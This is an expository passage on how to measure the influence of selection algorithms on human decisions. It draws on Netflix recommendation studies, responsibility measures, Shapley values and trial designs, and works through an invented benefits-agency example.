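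The estimated effect of Netflix's recommendations depends heavily on the alternative they are compared with. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses data on two million US users to estimate how engagement, measured by whether people watched something, would change if Netflix filled its homepage differently. Engagement would fall by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by only 4% with a method similar to the one Netflix used about ten years earlier.

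These figures are far smaller than a simple count would give. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), 80% of nearly 97 billion hours of viewing on Netflix came from recommendations. This counts where people found what they watched, but many would have found the same title, or another one, without the current recommendations.

However, a fall in total engagement is different from a displacement share. In the agency, the equivalent figure is the 22% fall in corrections, from 90 to 70, but 72% of the corrections would have gone to someone else or not happened at all. The share of Netflix users who would have watched a different title may similarly be much larger than 16%.

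Zielnicki and colleagues also tried to explain why people are more likely to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them than an average user is to watch it without the recommendation. They attributed 51.3% of the difference to tastes those people already had, 6.8% to the effect of showing the title to anyone at all, and 41.9% to choosing people whom the recommendation was especially likely to sway. These are estimates from a statistical model, though its predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with the results of a randomised experiment. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

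In Senegal's tax experiment, only about one in ten of the firms that the algorithm chose were also on the inspectors' list, which gives a rough displacement share of about 90% for real selections. The share would probably have been somewhat lower if the inspectors had filled every place on the programme. It covers which firms were due for an audit, not which ones had to pay more tax.

The algorithm's displacement share is 72%, but by the same reasoning the staff's share is 100%. If nobody had reviewed any claims, the agency would have made none of the 90 corrections. Despite its name, the displacement share therefore doesn't divide the corrections between the algorithm and the staff.

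The measure also gives the algorithm no credit for the 25 payments that staff would have found anyway. An earlier model of responsibility gives partial credit in such cases. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) explains that this earlier model gives each agent a score of $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's action made the difference. For each of the 65 payments, the flag made the difference, so $N$ is 0 and the flag scores 1. For each of the other 25, the flag would have made the difference only if staff had not been going to pick that claim, so $N$ is 1 and the flag scores a half. The total is 77.5 of the 90 corrections, or 86%.

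### Counting bits

Another approach measures how far each step narrows the possibilities, using the *bit*, the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely options. Choosing one of $n$ such options takes $\log_2 n$ bits. If software cuts 100 job candidates to five and a recruiter picks one, the calculation is

$$\underbrace{\log_2 \frac{100}{5}}_{\text{software: } 4.32} + \underbrace{\log_2 5}_{\text{recruiter: } 2.32} = \underbrace{\log_2 100}_{\text{total: } 6.64}$$

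By this measure, the software does 65% of the narrowing and the recruiter 35%. The shares add up to 100%, and anyone who knows the three candidate counts can calculate them without running an experiment. The measure also shows that the person who makes the final choice may have done less than half of the choosing.

But the calculation assumes that all 100 candidates were equally likely to get the job before the software ran. Suppose instead that five were obviously strong and each had a 16% chance, or 80% in total. A list of those five then supplies only $\log_2(1/0.8)$, or 0.32 bits, because it was largely expected. The recruiter still supplies 2.32 bits, so the software's share falls from 65% to 12%. To use realistic probabilities, an employer has to know whom it would have hired without the software, so it still needs a comparison.

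The measure also doesn't reflect the quality of the selection. Software supplies 4.32 bits whether it picks five candidates at random, the five best or the five worst. For some purposes this is right, since a candidate whom the software leaves out at random is just as excluded as one it leaves out for a reason. But the measure can't show whether the software chose with any skill.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposes a measure that does take quality into account. It ranks all possible outcomes by desirability and counts how many are at least as good as the one that occurred. If the employer hires the best of 100 candidates, only one outcome is that good, so the score is $\log_2(100/1)$, or 6.64 bits. If a recruiter sees five random candidates and always picks the best of them, the hire is on average about the 17th best of the 100, which scores 2.6 bits. If the software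 lists the top five and the recruiter picks one at random, the hire is on average the third best, which scores 5.1 bits.

This measure separates skilled from random narrowing only where people agree on the ranking, and two recruiters often won't. It also gives a large improvement and a tiny one the same score if they involve the same number of places in the ranking. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, suggests replacing the count of outcomes with the probability of doing at least as well by default. One reader replied that working out the right default is basically the entire problem.

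Douer and Meyer use information theory to directly estimate the human's share of causal responsibility for an outcome. Their measure is the fraction of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once you know what the machine did. The method is meant for intelligent systems and automation in general. They demonstrated it on autonomous weapons and found that the human share is often low even when people have major functions in the system.

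If all candidates are equally likely, this measure gives the recruiter the same 35%. It can also be applied to the benefits claims. Knowing which claims the algorithm flagged removes about 58% of the uncertainty over whether the agency will correct a given claim, leaving 42% as the staff's share. But knowing a random list would still remove 44%, because staff correct nothing outside the list. So most of the algorithm's score comes from having a list at all, rather than from which claims are on it.

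The method assumes that the people and the machine don't change over time, and it needs good data on how both behave. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) tested the method in the laboratory and found it useful for predicting people's actual and perceived responsibility. The paper concludes that a person will contribute little if the system is far more capable than they are, whatever their formal role.

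### Dividing the credit

The *Shapley value*, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides a joint result among the parties that produced it. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that it was originally meant to divide a financial surplus fairly among producers who had worked together. Each party's share is the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining.

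For the benefits agency, this requires a figure for every combination of parties. Suppose staff would review a random list if there were no algorithm, and nobody would correct anything if there were no staff. A random list of 400 contains about 20 errors, and staff find nine in ten of them.

| Who takes part | Corrected payments |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| The algorithm's list alone | 0 |
| Staff alone, with a random list | 18 |
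| Both | 90 |

If the list comes first, it adds 0 and staff then add 90. If staff come first, they add 18 and the list then adds 72. The averages are

$$\text{list} = \frac{0 + 72}{2} = 36 \qquad \text{staff} = \frac{90 + 18}{2} = 54$$

The list gets credit for 40% of the 90 corrections and staff for 60%. This is a reasonable answer to whose work the corrections are, since they required both the list and the staff, and the credits add up to 90.

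However, the split depends on the baseline and the number of parties. If staff without the algorithm would choose their own claims and correct 70 payments, the list's credit falls from 36 to 10. Suppose instead that the baseline is the original random list, but the managers who fund the reviews count as a third party, and nobody can correct anything without them. The list's credit then falls to 24, even though the list is the same, because the managers share the credit. Staff and managers get 33 each.

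A more basic limitation is that credit for a result is different from control over it. If another algorithm picked 400 entirely different claims and also led to 90 corrections, the list's credit would still be 36, although the agency would be correcting entirely different people's payments. If none of the 400 claims on a list contained errors, the list's credit would be −9, because staff would correct nothing and so do worse than with a random list. But that list would determine who faces an investigation as fully as the original list did.

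Political scientists face the same problem when they measure voting power. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) distinguishes power as a share of a prize from power as influence over the outcome. The Shapley value estimates the share of a fixed prize that a voter can expect. Influence requires a different measure, such as the probability that a voter could reverse the result by changing her vote, assuming that everyone votes at random.

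They illustrate this with a committee of three equal members, each of whom can expect a third of the prize whatever the voting rule. Under unanimity, a member's vote changes the result only when both of the others vote yes, which has a probability of 1/4. Under majority rule, it changes the result when the others split, which has a probability of 1/2. Switching from unanimity to majority rule therefore doubles each member's influence without changing her expected share of the prize. Influence also doesn't add up like money, and Felsenthal and Machover (2005) argue in *Voting power measurement* that treating it as if it did has caused much confusion in the field.

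The sociologist James Coleman made a similar point in 1971, according to their account. He argued that the usual question is whether a group will take an action, and that the consequences are seldom a prize the winners can divide. The Shapley value therefore suits a dispute over how much of a saving a department should attribute to its software, but it is a poor guide to whether the software had too much say in whom the department investigated.

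It can also assign blame oddly. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that a party that contributes more to a task may receive more of the blame. A caseworker who reviews twice as many claims as a colleague has more chances to make a mistake, but few people would think her more blameworthy for that alone.

### Finding out what would have happened otherwise

The figures of 18, 70 and 25 are invented. A real agency would have to estimate its own, and the experiment it chooses determines which ones it can learn.

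The agency can have staff review some claims drawn at random. Their results show roughly what a fully random list would produce, which gives the 18. A milder option is to change the list only slightly. Netflix randomly raised or lowered the share of recommendations from different categories and recorded what people watched instead. An agency could do the same with claims near its cut-off, but it would learn little about claims far below the cut-off.

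An experiment can also randomise which model people see. In the admissions experiment, Lee and colleagues showed officers a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. Applications reached officers regardless of their score, so the experiment tested the effect of advice. The same design could test selection if each model produced a shortlist and the recruiter received one of the two at random.

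Suppose two models each list 40 applicants, 30 of whom are on both lists, and a coin toss decides which list the recruiter sees, and so which ten of the other 20 applicants. If, over many vacancies, applicants on only one list get an interview 20% of the time when the recruiter sees that list and 1% when the recruiter sees the other, being on the list shown raises their chance of an interview by 19 percentage points. The employer can learn this without using a model it believes to be worse. But the two models may share blind spots, and the test provides no information about applicants whom both leave out.

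A third option is to randomise access, so that some staff get the algorithm's list while others select cases in their usual way. If the two groups work on similar pools, this would show that the first makes 90 corrections and the second 70, but not how many of the 90 would have happened without the list. If all 70 were among the 90, the displacement share would be 22%, and if none were, it would be 100%.

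To narrow that range, the agency needs both selections from the same pool. In *parallel human selection*, staff choose their own list before they see the algorithm's, as Senegal's inspectors did. Staff then review the claims on both lists without knowing which list each came from. This gives the 25, 65 and 45 directly, but it could require nearly 800 reviews instead of 400. The agency could save time by reviewing a random quarter of the claims that only staff chose, but the figure for the 45 would then be less precise.

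Parallel selection also lacks a purely human baseline, because nobody can read 10,000 claims before choosing 400. Staff will rely on search tools, rules of thumb or tip-offs, so the result measures what the algorithm changed compared with those methods.

When an experiment with two lists is impractical, evidence about what prompted people to act can help. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial of algorithm-assisted student advising at Georgia State University. The trial's researchers estimated that advisers had plausibly used information from outside the algorithm to target about two-thirds of their interventions. A count of the students the algorithm flagged would not have shown this.

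### Why a trial may not predict full use

In many experiments, the same person works with the algorithm on some cases and without it on others. In Dane County, Wisconsin, for example, a judge saw risk scores only for defendants whose case number was even. Researchers who compare the two groups of cases usually assume that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in the next.

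Raji and Liu give three reasons to doubt this. People who see recommendations only now and then may ignore them to keep their decisions consistent. People who can act on a limited number of high-risk cases may respond less to each warning as the number of warnings grows. And people who see the algorithm make mistakes may stop trusting it.

The first of these could hide a tool's whole effect. Suppose a judge ignores the scores unless she sees them in more than 60% of cases, and then always follows them. A trial that shows her the score in half of her cases will find no effect, but she would follow the score in every case once the court adopted the tool fully. Real judges are unlikely to be so extreme. Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate how such behaviour could change the results, but they didn't show that the judge there behaved in any of these ways.

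People may also change as they gain experience with an algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this possibility. They define four effects, which an invented hospital can illustrate. After a year, doctors make the following share of decisions correctly:

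| Doctors' experience with the algorithm | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Have it today for the first time | 76% |
| Have had it all year | 73% |
| Had it all year, but not today | 66% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain when doctors first use the algorithm, 76 − 70, or 6 points. The *habituation effect* is the change once they are used to it, 73 − 76, or −3 points. These add up to the *global effect* of 3 points, which is what the hospital gains by adopting the algorithm permanently. The *skilling effect* compares doctors who have lost access with those who never had it, 66 − 70, or −4 points. A negative figure suggests that doctors have become worse at working alone.

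A trial that reported only the 3 points would miss both the fading benefit and the loss of skill, which call for different responses. A benefit may fade because doctors have begun to accept every recommendation or to ignore them all, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. If the algorithm does harm at first but helps later, the hospital could train doctors before they use it on real patients.

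Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design to estimate all four effects. It randomly assigns some people to have the algorithm throughout and some never to have it. Others gain or lose access at different times during the trial. At any point in the trial, researchers can then compare new users, experienced users, former users and people who have never used it.

Randomising case by case can't separate these groups, and it also tends to get the global effect wrong. Suppose the algorithm is right 80% of the time, each person sees it in half of their cases, and constant use would make people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. Under one of the models in the paper, a long trial would understate the algorithm's benefit by

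$$(1 - 0.5) \times (2 \times 0.8 - 1) \times 0.2 = 0.06$$

or 6 percentage points, because the participants are only half as used to the algorithm as they would be in full use. If people instead learn to ignore an algorithm that makes mistakes, the trial will overstate the benefit.

The proposed design needs many decision-makers. In simulations based on the same model, it estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only when there were at least about 175 of them, or almost 3,700 if constant use raised agreement by 5 points instead of 20. Peru's experiment had 95 analysts. A small agency might therefore get a more accurate estimate from case-by-case randomisation, even though that design is biased, but it would learn nothing about habituation or lost skills.

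Wang and Baiocchi used mathematics and simulations to study an algorithm that makes one recommendation per case and doesn't change during the trial. They did not study lists. They also assumed that one person's use of the algorithm doesn't affect a colleague's decisions, which may be false where staff share a limited budget or number of beds.

Similar changes could still affect the measurement of selection. Caseworkers who have worked from an algorithm's list for years may become worse at finding suspicious claims themselves. Suppose they would now correct only 40 payments, instead of 70, if they chose their own 400 claims, and that 10 of those 40 are among the algorithm's 90. The displacement share would rise from 72% to 89%, although the algorithm picks the same claims as before. An agency that wants a human baseline should therefore measure it before introducing the algorithm and keep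 some staff in practice at choosing claims afterwards.

### How many decisions did the system shape?

Governments, journalists and researchers who want to add up the decisions that algorithms influence across many organisations need a rule for what to count. A public register that lists systems doesn't provide one. Without a rule, the benefits agency alone could report any of four totals.

| Count a decision if | Total |
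|---|---|
| The algorithm took the final action without a person | 0 |
| Staff corrected the payment after a flag | 90 |
| The algorithm put the claim in front of staff | 400 |
| The algorithm scored the claim | 10,000 |

The total is 0 because a person made every correction. Counting this way is simple, and it keeps responsibility with someone who can explain the decision and correct it. But the total would still be 0 if staff approved every flag in 20 seconds, and it would be 0 for most systems in which an algorithm chooses the options. If leaving a claim unreviewed also counts as an action, the total rises to 9,600.

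Counting the 90 corrections is useful because each one affected someone's money and the agency can check every case in its files. DWP did something similar when it credited its advances model with savings from the requests that staff had rejected. But 25 of the 90 corrections would have happened anyway, and the count leaves out 45 others that the algorithm's list prevented. It also leaves out 300 people who were reviewed for nothing. A worse algorithm would lead to fewer corrections and so seem less influential, even if it sent investigators to just as many homes.

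The count of 400 reviews best measures the burden of being investigated, which people bear whether or not staff find an error. Counting reviews does not require guessing what would otherwise have happened. However, the budget fixes the total, so a lottery would also produce 400 reviews. For a job shortlist, the same rule counts the applicants who got a chance and omits those who lost one.

Counting all 10,000 claims fixes that omission. Every claimant's chance of a review depended on the score, and for a rejected job applicant the low score may be the only thing that mattered. Yet at least 9,200 of the claims would have gone unreviewed whether the algorithm or the staff made the list, because each list has only 400 places. The count would also double if the agency took over another 10,000 obviously sound claims, even though the same 400 people would face a review.

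Under the last rule, a few systems would dominate a national total. The software that screens Medicare claims would alone add more than a billion a year. Under the first rule, it might add nothing for claims that an investigator then decides.

When most people say that an algorithm shaped a decision, they probably mean that the decision would otherwise have turned out differently. In the agency, this was true of 110 payments, of which staff corrected 65 because of the list and left 45 uncorrected because of it. This total includes people on both sides of the cut-off but covers only changes in payments, so the agency would need a separate count of people who faced a review because of the list. The agency also has to state what it is comparing the list with, since the total would be different for a lottery or an older model.

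### What a record needs to contain

Since people will go on disagreeing about the rule, an organisation should keep the facts that let others apply their own. At a minimum, these are:

1. The pool, meaning which cases the algorithm scored, when, and what made a case eligible.
2. The score or rank of every case, including those left out, with the version of the algorithm and the cut-off.
3. How each reviewed case reached a person, whether through the algorithm, a colleague's nomination, a random draw or some other route.
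4. Whether a person opened the case, and which score or recommendation they saw.
5. What the person decided and what finally happened, including any change on appeal.
6. Another selection from the same pool, made by staff, a different model or a lottery, with the results for at least a sample of the cases it picked.

The first five items are enough to recalculate the override rate and the totals of 0, 90, 400 and 10,000. The displacement share and the total of 110 also need the sixth. The organisation has to make that other selection when the algorithm runs, because staff who choose claims a year later will know things that nobody knew then.

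Each entry should also carry a code that stays with the case. Otherwise, a claim that passes through three filters may count as three decisions, and a person who applies for ten jobs may look like ten people.

Such a record puts privacy at risk, because the agency would be storing fraud scores for 9,600 people whom nobody investigated. Another department might later treat an old score as a reason for suspicion. The agency can reduce this risk by replacing names with codes, limiting who may look at the scores and deleting them after a fixed period. If it deletes them as soon as staff have their list, nobody will be able to work out who came just below the cut-off.
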